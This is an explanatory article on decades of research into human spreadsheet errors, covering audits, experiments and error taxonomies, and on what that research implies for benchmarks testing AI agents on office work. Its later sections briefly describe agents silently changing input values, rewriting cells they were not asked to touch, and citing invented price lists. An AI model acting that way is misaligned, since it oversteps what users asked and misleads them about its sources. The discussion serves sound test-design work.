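# What research on human spreadsheet errors teaches about testing AI agents on office work

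## Spreadsheets, audits and the testing of AI agents

A spreadsheet holds numbers, text and formulas in a grid of cells and recalculates its results whenever someone changes a number. Companies, governments and scientists use spreadsheets to price contracts, allocate public money, count votes and analyse data. The formulas amount to a program, but few of the people who write them have any training as programmers. Since the 1980s, researchers have measured how often these people make mistakes, how many of the mistakes reviewers find, and how often a wrong figure results. AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps, now build, edit and check spreadsheets too. Their developers and outside researchers test them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of graded tasks. In designing these tests, they face problems that spreadsheet researchers encountered long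 before.

### How a spreadsheet calculates

In 1998, Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii and a co-author, Sprague, published a small laboratory task in which a contractor must bid to build a wall. Grossman and Hsu (2026) reprint an adapted version in *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis*. The wall is 20 feet long, 6 feet tall and 2 feet thick, and can be lava rock or brick. Lava rock costs $3 per cubic foot and brick costs $2. Either wall takes two workers three eight-hour days. Each worker earns $10 an hour, and benefits add 20% to wages. The bid is the expected cost plus 30%.

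Someone could solve this problem in a workbook (a spreadsheet file) with two worksheets (pages). The Inputs worksheet holds the numbers from the problem, one per cell. Each cell's address is its column letter followed by its row number. The hourly wage is in B6, the price of lava rock in B9 and the price of brick in C9. The Bid worksheet holds the formulas, with lava rock in column B and brick in column C.

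| Row on the Bid worksheet | Formula in column B | Lava rock (dollars) | Brick (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, Material | `=Inputs!$B$1*Inputs!$B$2*Inputs!$B$3*Inputs!B9` | 720.00 | 480.00 |
| 3, Labour | `=Inputs!$B$4*Inputs!$B$5*Inputs!$B$6*(1+Inputs!$B$7)` | 576.00 | 576.00 |
| 4, Bid | `=(B2+B3)*(1+Inputs!$B$8)` | 1,684.80 | 1,372.80 |

The prefix `Inputs!` links a formula to the other worksheet, so a new hourly wage there changes both bids. The author writes each formula once, for lava rock, and copies it to the brick column; the original is called the root formula. Copying a formula one column to the right also shifts its references one column to the right, so the brick column uses the brick price in C9. Dollar signs prevent this shift, so both columns keep referring to the single cell that holds the wage.

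If the author forgets the dollar signs in the reference to the wage, the lava rock column stays correct, but in the brick column the reference shifts to C6, an empty cell that the program treats as zero. This removes the labour cost, so the brick bid falls from 1,372.80 to 624.00, and nothing on the screen marks the cell. If the author instead forgets the second worker, the bids are 1,310.40 for lava rock and 998.40 for brick, and the difference between them is still correct.

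Excel displays a code such as #DIV/0! when it cannot resolve a formula. In *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) judge that developers probably catch most of these errors while building the spreadsheet. Excel displays no such code when a formula sums the wrong range, because the formula still works, or when someone hard-codes a number by typing it into a formula or over one. In *Spreadsheet Errors*, Panko (2000) explains that a number typed over a formula is likely to be right for the person who typed it and wrong for whoever reuses the file with other inputs. Many people check a spreadsheet by looking over the results to see if they are reasonable, which Panko called a "whiskey cure", a popular remedy that does little.

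Large organisations have acted on believable but wrong numbers. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) classifies 121 publicly reported failures from 1995 to 2026. In January 1995, an accountant at Fidelity's Magellan fund left the minus sign off a net capital loss of 1.3 billion dollars. The estimated distribution to shareholders was therefore off by about 2.6 billion dollars, and the fund had to take back a dividend it had promised. In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a widely cited result on public debt and growth. Critics later found that an averaging formula had left out five countries, and they also disputed other choices in the analysis. Public reports like these cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because errors that go unnoticed or are caught in time do not reach the press.

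### The people who study the errors

Much of the systematic evidence on spreadsheet errors goes back to Panko, who ran experiments, compiled other researchers' audits and experiments into summary tables, and compared the results with error rates in typing, proofreading and programming. At Dartmouth College's Tuck School of Business, Stephen Powell, Kenneth Baker and Barry Lawson ran the Spreadsheet Engineering Research Project. The school's *Products & Publications* page lists the project's papers from a survey with 1,600 responses, four papers on errors, and an audit protocol that others can download and repeat. The field's regular meeting is the conference of the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group (EuSpRIG). Researchers in Greenwich and Cardiff founded the group in March 1999 with HM Customs & Excise, a British tax authority, according to *Stop That Subversive Spreadsheet!* (Chadwick,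 2007). Its first conference, in July 2000, drew 50 delegates, according to *An Insight into Spreadsheet User Behaviour* (Croll, 2011). The July 2026 conference was titled "Spreadsheets, AI Agents, Trust, and Governance". A notice from the project-finance association IPFA, *EuSpRIG (European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group) 2026 Annual Conference*, lists sessions on benchmarking language models and on AI-generated financial commentary.

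### Audits and experiments

In a field audit, outsiders examine spreadsheets that an organisation uses in its work. *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2009) reports the best documented audit, which covered 50 workbooks from consulting firms, a bank, a college, an energy company, a state agency and other sources. The auditors were students and recent graduates with several years of Excel experience and about ten hours of training. Following an eleven-step protocol, they ran two programs that map the formulas and flag suspicious cells, checked the flagged cells, read every remaining formula, then varied the inputs to see how the results changed.

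The advantage of this method is that it uses real files, but the auditor has no answer key. The Tuck auditors had no access to the people who had built the workbooks, so they sometimes accepted a suspicious formula because they could not be sure it was wrong. They also could not detect most errors in the input data. An auditor of the wall workbook, for example, would see a wage of 10 dollars and could not know that the contract set it at 12. Mistakes in use, such as a bad sort or an outdated version of the file, also leave little trace in the cells. Powell and colleagues concluded that they had almost certainly underestimated the true error rates, so an audit result is best read as a minimum. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) adds that the inspectors spent a mean of only 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet, including software runs,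 and may have missed the human errors that such software cannot find.

In a development experiment, participants build a spreadsheet from a written problem, and the researcher compares it with a known solution, which an audit lacks. In principle, this comparison catches every error. The researcher can also watch participants work. In a 1987 study, Brown and Gould filmed nine experienced users and recorded their keystrokes, which let them distinguish typing slips from failures of reasoning. An auditor who finds the same wrong formula in a finished file usually cannot tell which caused it.

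This control limits the size of the spreadsheets. Most of those in the experiments that Panko tabulated had 25 to 50 cells, and most of the participants were undergraduates. When other researchers asked 72 developers in four firms to describe one of their own models, these models averaged 6,000 cells. Working spreadsheets also tend to be built by a team over a long period, and people use them repeatedly, which gives them chances to notice old errors and introduce new ones.

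Inspection experiments measure how well people find errors in a spreadsheet. The researcher plants errors, asks participants to find them, and calculates the detection rate, which is the share they find. Because the researcher knows which cells are correct, they can also count false positives, the correct cells that a participant reports as wrong. But the planted errors are only those the researcher thought of, and participants know they are looking for errors, unlike someone who opens a colleague's budget at work. Powell and colleagues note in their review that participants in most of these studies had not been taught how to look for errors.

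Researchers disagree about how far the methods support one another. Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, relies on convergent validation. He argues that if surveys, experiments and inspections of working files give comparable results, and those results also match the error rates in programming and writing, one can trust them despite the faults of each method. The Tuck group argued that laboratory and field conditions differ in so many ways that nobody yet knows how the difference affects error rates, and that the field studies themselves used different definitions, search methods and kinds of spreadsheet. On exact rates, the Tuck group's objection is stronger than Panko's argument, because two percentages can agree by accident when the researchers counted different things. The objection is weaker against Panko's broader claim that errors are common, which the Tuck group's own audit supports.

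### How a benchmark tests an agent

Each task in an agent benchmark includes an instruction and usually a file. A harness, the software around the model, gives the agent its tools and limits its time or steps. When the agent stops, a grader compares its output with a standard prepared by experts.

One way to make that standard is to start from the end. For *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a benchmark of 321 business tasks, financial experts built complete workbooks from company reports and similar data. Each finished workbook is the reference solution. The experts then removed part of it, or injected errors, and wrote an instruction to complete or repair the file. Two further experts solved every task from the damaged file and the instruction alone, and the team revised the task until the solutions agreed. The agent works through a command line and a workbook viewer for at most 50 turns. For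 most tasks the grader then computes two numbers. One is the share of the cells needing change that now hold the right value. The other is task accuracy, the share of tasks in which every cell in the workbook matches the reference. An average task requires changes to almost 600 cells, so a single wrong cell hardly moves the first number and fails the whole task on the second. (Charts need a different method, a list of criteria that an AI model applies.)

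Other office work ends in an answer rather than a file. In *GDP.xlsx*, Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) gave agents 70 requests that professionals had written about complete workbooks and data files. Experts broke down each acceptable answer into yes-or-no criteria, about eleven per task. In more than half of the tasks, some criteria require the answer to include every member of a set, such as every qualifying tenancy, and others forbid extra ones. A second AI agent judges the answer on each criterion, opening the file if it needs to check a claim. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. Gemini 4 Argon, the best of 20 configurations in September 2026, passed 38.3% of its attempts.

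An agent that builds a workbook for a benchmark does the same kind of task as a participant in a development experiment, and one that repairs planted errors does the same kind of task as a participant in an inspection experiment. Grossman and Hsu tested an agent this way in spring 2026, when they gave the wall problem and four other business problems to Claude for Excel, an AI add-in. They compared the results with models they knew to be correct, before and after changing some inputs. They judged the workbooks from the two stronger model tiers correct, although in the largest case the agent had altered one data value. However, they and their students had already given the wall problem to language models dozens of times. A known answer is very useful in a laboratory experiment, but it makes the test less reliable if the model has already been exposed to it. Claude also solved an exercise that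 they believe no model had been given before. Garre and colleagues keep 67 of their 70 tasks private to prevent such exposure.

Agents also produce believable wrong numbers. On the harder tasks in *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial workbooks, the files remained complete and well structured, but their calculations were more often wrong. Some agents calculated payroll as if a full monthly salary were paid twice a month.

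Designers of tests for AI agents can learn from researchers who study human spreadsheet errors, because both have to decide what counts as an error, how to count errors, who can find them and whom to compare with. The Tuck auditors found a worksheet that showed 4% next to the label "Inflation" while the formula used 3.5%. They recorded a wrong result but conceded that the spreadsheet may have been numerically correct. *SpreadsheetBench 2* avoids such cases by admitting only tasks with a single determinate solution. This makes grading clear-cut but excludes work in which professional judgement allows several correct spreadsheet models.

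Counting errors is no simpler. The missing dollar signs in the wall workbook are one error instance, but if the contractor had offered fifty kinds of stone, the same mistake would have made 49 cells wrong. A client who wanted lava rock would still have received the right price. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008) found that many errors in working files had no effect on the numbers, while some had large effects on key results. In an experiment with people working in Google Sheets, Kale (2026) reports error rates of 30% to 83% for four of the five risks it examined and compares them with Panko's range of 1% to 5%. The two are not directly comparable, because Kale's figures are shares of participants who made a particular error and Panko's are shares of cells.

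Graders can miss errors, just as other reviewers do. Comparing an agent's work with a reference solution exposes any departure from the expected values, but the comparison is only as reliable as the reference the experts built. A judge that reads and interprets the work has to notice the errors, and people who inspect spreadsheets on their own find only about half of them.

The laboratory studies specify whether their participants were undergraduates or experienced developers, while benchmark tables mostly compare models with other models. Experts solved the tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* when checking them, but the team then revised each task until the experts agreed, so their work cannot show how often a competent professional would have failed the same test on the first attempt.

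## Kinds of spreadsheet error

Researchers have classified spreadsheet errors by cause, form, effect on the results and the stage of work at which they arose. Powell and colleagues reviewed these schemes and found none that researchers generally accept. They thought this might be unavoidable, because a scheme that suits a laboratory may not suit an audit. Benchmark designers must also choose how to classify errors, and their choice affects how much a developer can learn from a score about why an agent failed.

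Four errors in the wall workbook, each made by changing one formula, show how the main classification schemes differ.

| Error | What the formula does | Lava rock bid (dollars) | Brick bid (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Calculates as intended | 1,684.80 | 1,372.80 |
| Missing dollar signs | The labour formula, once copied to the brick column, reads an empty cell instead of the wage | 1,684.80 | 624.00 |
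| Typed benefits rate | The labour formula multiplies by 1.2 instead of referring to the benefits cell | 1,684.80 | 1,372.80 |
| Missing worker | The labour formula leaves out the number of workers | 1,310.40 | 998.40 |
| Wrong markup | The bid formula divides the cost by 0.7 instead of multiplying it by 1.3, as if the 30% were a share of the price | 1,851.43 | 1,508.57 |

### Mechanical, logic and omission errors

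The first spreadsheet researchers mostly listed the errors they came across. In 1993, Galletta and colleagues separated domain errors, which come from misunderstanding a subject such as accounting, from device errors, which come from misusing the computer or the spreadsheet program. Panko and Halverson published the first full classification in 1996, and Panko revised it in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008).

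Panko and Halverson began with the effect of an error. A quantitative error makes a bottom-line value wrong, meaning a figure that the reader of the spreadsheet will use. A qualitative error leaves the current figures right but makes a wrong one more likely later. They then divided quantitative errors by cause:

- Mechanical errors are slips in typing or in pointing to a cell.
- Logic errors come from choosing the wrong method, or from writing the wrong formula for the right method.
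- Omission errors leave out something the model needs, often because the builder misread the situation.

They based this division broadly on a 1984 study by Allwood, who observed students solving mathematical problems. The students made 327 errors. About six in ten were errors of execution, such as a wrong calculation, and the students caught 83% of these unprompted. Skipped steps made up only 9% of the errors, but the students caught none of them, so skipped steps accounted for 29% of the errors that remained. If spreadsheet errors follow a similar pattern, someone who knows which causes are common can choose checks that target them.

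Among the four examples, the wrong markup is a logic error and the missing worker is an omission. The typed benefits rate is a qualitative error because both bids are right, but it can become quantitative without anyone changing the formula. If the benefits rate rises to 25%, the lava rock bid should rise to 1,716.00 dollars, but the formula still gives 1,684.80. There is some evidence for this risk. Teo and Tan found in 1997 that students who typed numbers into formulas made more errors when they later changed the assumptions.

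The missing dollar signs are a quantitative error. The error is mechanical if the builder knew how copying works but forgot the signs, and a logic error if the builder had never learned what the signs do, though the formula is the same in both cases.

Panko and Halverson tested whether two people would classify errors alike by each examining spreadsheets that students had built alone or in groups of two or four. They found the same 209 quantitative errors and disagreed about how to classify only one mistake, which occurred in three spreadsheets. The students had added expenses to revenue instead of subtracting them, which one researcher called a logic error and the other a mechanical error. After a discussion, they settled on mechanical. Agreement was very high, but the two researchers had designed the error categories themselves and knew the correct solution. Their agreement also does not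 prove that they had identified the cause, since a plus sign looks the same whether the student mistyped it or misunderstood income.

Panko and Halverson also divided logic errors by how easily a colleague can prove that they are errors. A Eureka error is obvious once someone points it out. A Cassandra error is hard to prove, and they saw groups ignore members who warned about one. The wrong markup could be a Cassandra error, because some businesses do quote profit as a share of the price.

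### A tree of errors

*Classification of Spreadsheet Errors* (Rajalingham, Chadwick and Knight, 2008), which the Greenwich researchers first presented at EuSpRIG's conference in 2000, uses a far more detailed scheme, arranged as a tree. The tree first separates software faults from user errors, then divides user errors into quantitative and qualitative ones. Quantitative errors are either accidents or failures of reasoning. Accidents are grouped by who made them: the developer, the person who enters data or the person who interprets the results. Each of these people can omit, alter or duplicate something. Failures of reasoning are divided into those caused by poor knowledge of the subject or its mathematics and those caused by poor knowledge of the spreadsheet program. Qualitative errors include confusing layouts, out-of-date data and formulas that are hard to maintain.

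The main advantage of the tree is that it covers errors by people other than the developer, which Panko and Halverson had not considered. For example, a user might enter data in row 100 when the total adds up only rows 8 to 99, or sort some columns of a table but not the others.

The classification's many branches make errors harder to categorize. In one example, a table lists the staff numbers, basic wages and overtime wages for each grade, and the last column asks for the average wage. More than 80% of surveyed students averaged the basic and overtime wages instead of dividing total wages by the number of staff. Rajalingham and colleagues attribute this to misunderstanding the program's AVERAGE function, but the students may equally have misunderstood which average the table required.

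The 20% benefits rate typed into the labour formula fits two branches of the classification, because the rate is also on the Inputs worksheet. Typing it into the formula is hard-coding, the standard example of a maintainability error, which is qualitative. It also matches an example of duplication, a quantitative and accidental error, in which a developer types a growth rate into one formula and also keeps it in an input cell.

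Rajalingham revised the tree in 2005. According to Panko, the new version gives two options at each step, because Rajalingham argued that branches with three or more made errors hard to place. Powell and colleagues' main objection, that the tree mixes several principles, still applies. Some branches depend on how people detect an error, others on its cause, and others on the stage of work. An error caused by ignorance of the subject can also happen while someone is modifying a formula, so it belongs in two places. Powell and colleagues also knew of no test of the tree on working spreadsheets.

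### Slips, lapses and mistakes

In his 2008 revision, Panko adopted a distinction between mistakes, slips and lapses that Donald Norman and James Reason had developed in general research on human error. A mistake is a wrong plan. Slips and lapses are errors in carrying out a correct plan. A slip is a wrong physical action, such as pressing the wrong key, and a lapse is a failure of memory.

Panko applied the distinction to spreadsheets in which 82 people had projected a company's income. Mechanical errors had made up 41% of all errors, which the new scheme divided into slips (19%) and lapses (22%). Many of the lapses occurred when participants had to read several unit costs for labour and materials over two years, which seems to have overloaded their memories. Such lapses can be harder to detect than slips, because a misremembered cost looks like any other number, whereas pointing to the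 wrong cell can leave an irregularity that a program or a reviewer can notice.

In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko replaced omissions with the broader class of modelling errors, which covers any error in the overall design. He also added input and output errors, and separated innocent errors from blameworthy acts, such as deliberately breaking a company's spreadsheet standards or choosing questionable assumptions to make a result look better. In a 2010 version of the classification, Panko and Aurigemma divided quantitative errors into planning errors, made before the person starts to fill in the cell, and execution errors, made while filling it in. They argue in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* that planning errors are less likely to leave a trace in the file.

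In these later versions, the missing dollar signs could be a slip, a lapse or a mistake. The missing worker is a mistake if the builder thought the job needed only one person, and a lapse if the builder planned for two and forgot. Typing the benefits rate into a formula is still a qualitative error, and it is also a violation if the builder knowingly broke a company rule against numbers in formulas.

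These classes correspond more closely to remedies, but using them requires knowing more about what the builder was thinking. Panko acknowledged this problem, noting that nearly all published classifications try to explain errors by an underlying theory, although nearly all research on spreadsheet errors examines finished spreadsheets.

### Six types that an auditor can see

Powell and colleagues at Tuck needed a scheme for classifying errors that auditors could apply from the file alone. They began with three categories: a wrong result with the current inputs, a wrong result with different but allowable inputs, and poor practice. They dropped poor practice because no two auditors could agree on it in specific cases. The second category was also ambiguous because auditors had to decide which inputs were allowable, and most spreadsheets produce errors if someone enters text instead of a number.

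The group eventually settled on six types, which Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*, define roughly as follows:

- Logic: the formula uses the wrong logic.
- Reference: the formula refers to the wrong cell or cells.
- Hard-coding: the formula contains one or more typed numbers.
- Copy/paste: the formula is wrong because someone misused copy and paste.
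- Data input: an input value is wrong.
- Omission: the formula leaves out a factor.

Even with these definitions, senior researchers had to review every audited workbook and decide which reported errors to include. The group then put its overall agreement at about 90%, the level Panko recommends as a goal, but does not explain how it calculated this figure. Because the figure describes the outcome after review, it does not show how often two auditors working alone would have chosen the same error type.

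The typed benefits rate is clearly hard-coding, but applying the rule takes some judgement. The correct labour formula also contains a typed number, the 1 in `(1+Inputs!$B$7)`, and few people would call that an error. An auditor who notices the wrong markup would classify it as a logic error. But without the contractor's instructions, the auditor cannot know whether the 30% was meant as an addition to cost or a share of the price, and might accept the formula.

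The missing dollar signs fit three of the six types. The brick formula refers to the wrong cell, the builder copied it without fixing the reference, and the cell it refers to is blank. The blank cell makes this an omission under the group's 2009 paper, which defines omission as a formula that is wrong because an input cell is blank. The auditors seem to have preferred the reference type. Their software flagged 316 cells that referred to blank cells, and they classified 285 of these as reference errors. The missing worker is an omission under the protocol's definition, but under the 2009 definition it would have to be a logic error, because no blank cell is involved.

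After the 50 audits, the group returned to its abandoned distinction between wrong results and poor practices and re-sorted every error. Most of the hard-coding was poor practice, and excluding poor practices roughly halved the cell error rate.

### Whether to classify by cause

The table below shows where the four errors belong in each scheme. Several have more than one possible class.

| Error | Panko and Halverson (1996) | Rajalingham and colleagues | Panko (2008 revision) | Powell and colleagues |
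|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing dollar signs | Mechanical or logic | Accidental, or ignorance of the program | Slip, lapse or mistake | Reference, copy/paste or omission |
| Typed benefits rate | Qualitative | Maintainability or duplication | Qualitative, possibly a violation | Hard-coding |
| Missing worker | Omission | Accidental omission, or ignorance of the subject | Lapse or mistake | Omission or logic |
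| Wrong markup | Logic | Ignorance of the subject or its mathematics | Mistake | Logic |

Classifying errors by cause is useful because the remedy depends on the cause. Training would help a builder who does not know what dollar signs do in a formula, but it would do little for one who knows and forgets. That builder needs a routine check after copying. A manager could not choose between these remedies from a count of reference errors.

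Classifying errors by cause is difficult because auditors usually cannot see the cause. *Asheetoxy* (Kulesz and Wagner, 2018) gives the example of a travel claim whose hotel total leaves out the row for water. The spreadsheet's author may have clicked on the wrong cell, may have believed that water was not a hotel cost, or may have wanted to reduce the refund and make it look like an accident. The paper therefore classifies only what an observer can establish, and it avoids the word "error". In its scheme, a person's wrong action can cause a defect in the file. A defect that can make results wrong is a fault, and a fault that makes them wrong with the current values produces a failure. If the failure has consequences outside the spreadsheet, there is a problem.

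These terms describe the benefits rate typed into the formula better than the division into quantitative and qualitative errors does. By these definitions, the formula contains a fault from the start, because it would give a wrong bid even if someone entered a correct new benefits rate. The failure appears only when the rate changes.

People can still disagree about how to classify an error when the classes are observable. Kulesz and Wagner asked seven researchers with software engineering backgrounds to classify 12 marked passages from press reports about spreadsheet failures. For the median passage, only four of the seven chose compatible terms, meaning the same term or one that includes the other. This was a hard test of the scheme because the press reports often described the consequences but gave little detail about the spreadsheet.

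Researchers can also go wrong by treating an error's visible type as its cause. In *Applying an Error Taxonomy to Examine Inexperienced Spreadsheet Users’ Planning and Execution*, Chan, Caputi and colleagues (2010) note that 82% of the errors in Panko and Aurigemma's student spreadsheets were planning errors, while the Tuck group classified only 32% of errors as logic errors, a category Chan and colleagues consider similar. They suggest that experience may partly explain the difference. But the two percentages measure different things, because the Tuck label describes a formula, and a typing slip can produce a formula with the wrong logic.

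Chan and colleagues tried to solve the problem by recording the screens of psychology students who were learning Excel. Two judges then classified each error as a planning error or an execution error. On the first recording, the judges agreed less than 70% of the time. They discussed their differences, refined the definitions and tried again with another student. After four rounds, agreement reached 97%.

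The judges then scored recordings of 11 other students, in which one found 768 errors and the other 789. Their counts for each student were closely correlated (0.85 to 0.97), but they could have reached similar totals from partly different errors. Some of the agreement also came from a convention. When a student repeated a planning error in the same cell, the judges counted the repetition as an execution error, reasoning that the student had probably forgotten the program's earlier warning. They scored only visible actions, so they left out omissions.

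Recording the process therefore makes it possible to classify many errors by cause, but judges still need detailed rules and practice.

### What changes for agents

An agent's log is more like these screen recordings than like an audited file, because the harness can save every command the agent runs, every file it opens and any notes it writes. Suppose an agent leaves the second worker out of the labour formula. The finished workbook is the same whether the error was in the plan or in its execution, but the agent's notes can show which. If they list two workers for 24 hours each, the plan was right and the error arose in execution, but if they list 24 hours of labour in total, the plan was already wrong.

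Logs may not show why a model made an error. A model's notes are part of its output and may not accurately describe how it arrived at a formula. An omission may leave no trace in the log, just as it leaves no action in a screen recording. Testers should therefore record the visible type of every error and add a cause only where the commands and notes support one.

Some human causes, such as pressing the wrong key, also need a new definition for agents. An agent can state the right cell address and then write the wrong one. Calling this an "execution error" avoids assuming that the mechanism is the same as in people. The missing dollar signs may also have a different effect. An agent that writes formulas with a program can fill the lava rock and brick cells separately, with the correct wage reference in each. Both bids are then right, and the missing signs cause an error only if a person later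 copies the formula to a new column.

Errors that experts plant in a benchmark are deliberate, unlike those people make by accident while working. *SpreadsheetBench 2*, for example, sorts its injected errors into ten types. Testing an agent on them can show which types it fails to find, but not why a person or an agent would make such errors.

Three kinds of agent failure don't fit well into the classes of human error. One is an edit outside the cells the user asked the agent to change. Suppose the contractor asks for a third column for granite, and the agent adds it correctly but also rewrites the brick formula. The tree has a class for accidental alterations, but the agent may have made the change on purpose, and the new formula may be better. The rules violations class, which Howe and Simkin proposed in 2006, fits more closely because it covers anything in the model that breaks a requirement.

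Another kind of error is a silently altered input, such as the data value that Claude for Excel changed in Grossman and Hsu's largest case. The Tuck group would call this a data input error. The group's auditors could seldom detect such errors, but a benchmark's grader can by comparing the inputs with the original file.

The last kind of error is an invented source. If the price of granite is missing, an agent might enter a plausible figure and attribute it to a supplier's price list that does not exist. Panko's nearest class is fraud, but fraud requires an intention to deceive, which a tester usually cannot establish. The tester can more safely record that the source does not exist or does not contain the figure.

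The next table matches classes of human error with agent failures and shows which failures a tester would find by comparing the agent's workbook with a reference solution.

| Human class | Agent failure | Would a comparison with a reference solution reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical or execution error | The notes name the wage cell, but the formula refers to another cell | Yes, if the value changes in a cell that the grader compares |
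| Logic or planning error | The agent treats the 30% markup as a share of the price | Yes, if the reference has the right interpretation |
| Omission | The agent leaves out the second worker | Yes, if the reference includes the second worker |
| Hard-coding | The agent types 1.2 instead of referring to the benefits rate | Not from the values; the grader must read the formulas or change the inputs |
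| Data input error | The agent changes the wage from 10 to 12 dollars without saying so | Yes, if the grader compares the input cells or results that depend on them |
| Accidental alteration or rules violation | The agent rewrites the brick formula when asked only to add granite | Only if the grader also checks cells outside the requested range, and their formulas where the values stay the same |
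| No close equivalent; fraud is the nearest | The agent cites a price list that does not exist | Not if the price matches the reference; the grader must check the source |
| Output or interpretation error | The workbook is right, but the agent's closing message gives the wrong bid | No, if the grader compares only the workbook |

Comparing final figures can also miss errors that cancel out. In an example by Kulesz and Wagner, the hotel total is 40 too low because it leaves out the water bill. Someone also entered a return fare in a cell that the formula counts twice, which adds 40 to the overall total. The overall total is therefore correct, and a grader would have to check the hotel total or the fare to find an error.

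Hard-coding is the most serious gap in the table, because people reuse workbooks with new inputs. *In Search of a Taxonomy for Classifying Qualitative Spreadsheet Errors* (2011) argues that certifying a spreadsheet for operational use requires checking for both quantitative and qualitative errors. A grader could test for the typed benefits rate, without classifying anything as poor practice, by changing the rate on the Inputs worksheet and checking whether both bids change as they should.

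## How many errors audits find in working spreadsheets, and how large they are

Hard-coding, or typing numbers into formulas, was the most common error the Tuck auditors found in working spreadsheets. Powell and colleagues counted 483 error instances in 50 workbooks, and 182 of them were hard-coded numbers. Few of these made a result wrong, which is the main reason the audit has two cell error rates. The rate is 1.79% of formula cells if poor practice counts as an error, and 0.87% if only wrong results count.

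### The audit of 50 workbooks

The researchers asked organisations for important, finished spreadsheets that had been in use for some time. They collected files on visits and through the Tuck School's alumni and faculty. They also took workbooks from websites where software companies show what their customers have built. No source supplied more than five. The researchers excluded files without formulas, very small files, and some that had broken links or complex macros (programs stored inside a workbook). The results therefore do not cover the most elaborate models or the small, quick calculations that are probably very common. Contributors chose which files to hand over, so the spreadsheets may be better than average.

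The workbooks had 270,722 formulas in total. The median workbook had five worksheets and 1,294 formulas. The smallest had 25 formulas and the largest had 63,731, almost a quarter of the total. Most formulas were copies of others. Powell and colleagues report a median of 105 or 193 unique formulas per workbook, because their two programs detect copying differently.

None of the auditors was a professional programmer or spreadsheet developer. They searched for errors in only five of the protocol's eleven steps. In the other six, they ran the programs XL Analyst and Spreadsheet Professional, copied the results to a record sheet, noted the workbook's purpose, functions and design, and recorded how long they had taken.

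The auditors found more errors with the maps that Spreadsheet Professional draws than with any other method. A map replaces each filled cell with a code for a label, a number or a formula and shows which formulas are copies, so a cell that breaks the pattern of its row stands out. The auditors found 213 of the 483 error instances with the maps, 166 with the same program's 25 tests, and 14 with XL Analyst. They found another 88 by reading the remaining formulas, and might have found more that way if they had done it first. About 90% of the tests' 62,719 flags were false alarms, pointing to cells that the auditors accepted as correct. The tests also missed 64% of the cells that the auditors classified as errors.

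The group expected varying the inputs to reveal many errors, but it revealed few. In many workbooks, the auditors could not easily tell inputs and outputs from other numbers. The method may still work for testing an agent's workbook, because a benchmark designer knows which cells are inputs and what the results should be.

### How the result depends on the definition

The table shows what each way of counting gives with and without poor practices. The rates per 1,000 formulas follow from the totals.

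| Measure | Including poor practice | Wrong results only |
|---|---|---|
| Workbooks with at least one error | 47 of 50 (94%) | 43 of 50 (86%) |
| Error instances | 483 | 281 |
| Error instances per 1,000 formulas | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Cells with errors | 4,855 (1.79%) | 2,353 (0.87%) |
| Highest cell error rate in one workbook | 28% | 17% |

The definition of an error affects the share of workbooks with errors much less than it affects the cell error rate. Most workbooks had several errors, so a workbook usually still had at least one wrong result after the researchers excluded poor practices.

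The definition also changes which of the group's six types of error seems most important.

| Type | All instances | All cells | Instances with wrong results | Cells with wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding | 182 | 2,111 | 31 | 191 |
| Reference | 159 | 1,074 | 137 | 857 |
| Logic | 106 | 1,389 | 89 | 1,073 |
| Copy/paste | 17 | 206 | 14 | 203 |
| Omission | 13 | 65 | 7 | 26 |
| Data input | 6 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
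| Total | 483 | 4,855 | 281 | 2,353 |

Hard-coding is the most common type of error when all errors are counted. Among errors that produce wrong results, reference errors are the most common, but logic errors affect the most cells because people had copied each faulty formula to about a dozen cells on average. The same audit could therefore be used to justify three different priorities for reducing errors in these companies.

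Error rates varied widely between workbooks. On the inclusive definition, 46% of workbooks had errors in fewer than 2% of their formula cells, and 70% had errors in fewer than 5%. Several had error rates above 10%, and the highest was 28%. One workbook contained 1,711 of the 4,855 cells with errors. When the researchers counted only wrong results, 90% of workbooks had error rates below 5%. Panko had cited an error rate of about 5% as normal for many human activities, which would suggest similar rates in most spreadsheets. Powell and colleagues concluded instead that the rate presumably depends on the situation being modelled and the developer's skills.

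The 1.79% comes from pooling all the formulas, which gives the most weight to the largest files. If each workbook counts equally, the average error rate must be at least 2.4%, since 15 workbooks had rates of 5% or more, including one at 28%, and another 12 had rates between 2% and 5%.

### Where the figures of 94% and 5.2% come from

Before the Tuck audit, the most familiar estimates were that 94% of working spreadsheets contain errors and that 5.2% of their cells are wrong. Both come from a table of field audits that Panko compiled and revised several times.

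An early version of Panko's list, from 2000, covered seven audits of 367 spreadsheets, and only 24% of the spreadsheets had errors. Of the 367, 273 came from a 1992 audit by Butler, a British tax official, who reported only errors large enough to require extra tax. In audits from 1997 onwards, 91% of the 54 spreadsheets had errors. Panko attributed the difference to better methods, because most of the older audits had used techniques unlikely to catch the majority of errors. He also noted that most audits had reported only substantial errors. Coopers & Lybrand, for example, had counted only spreadsheets whose results were off by at least 5%.

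In 2005, Panko averaged only the seven most recent audits. Two accounting firms, Coopers & Lybrand and KPMG, had supplied about half of the files. The others came from audits by Hicks, Lukasik, Butler, Clermont and colleagues, and Lawrence and Lee. Powell and colleagues reproduce the figures:

| Audit | Workbooks | Share with errors | Cell error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coopers & Lybrand, 1997 | 23 | 91% | Not available |
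| KPMG, 1998 | 22 | 91% | Not available |
| Hicks, 1995 | 1 | 100% | 1.2% |
| Lukasik, 1998 | 2 | 100% | 2.2% |
| Butler, 2000 | 7 | 86% | 0.4% |
| Clermont and colleagues, 2002 | 3 | 100% | 3.0% |
| Lawrence and Lee, 2004 | 30 | 100% | 6.9% |
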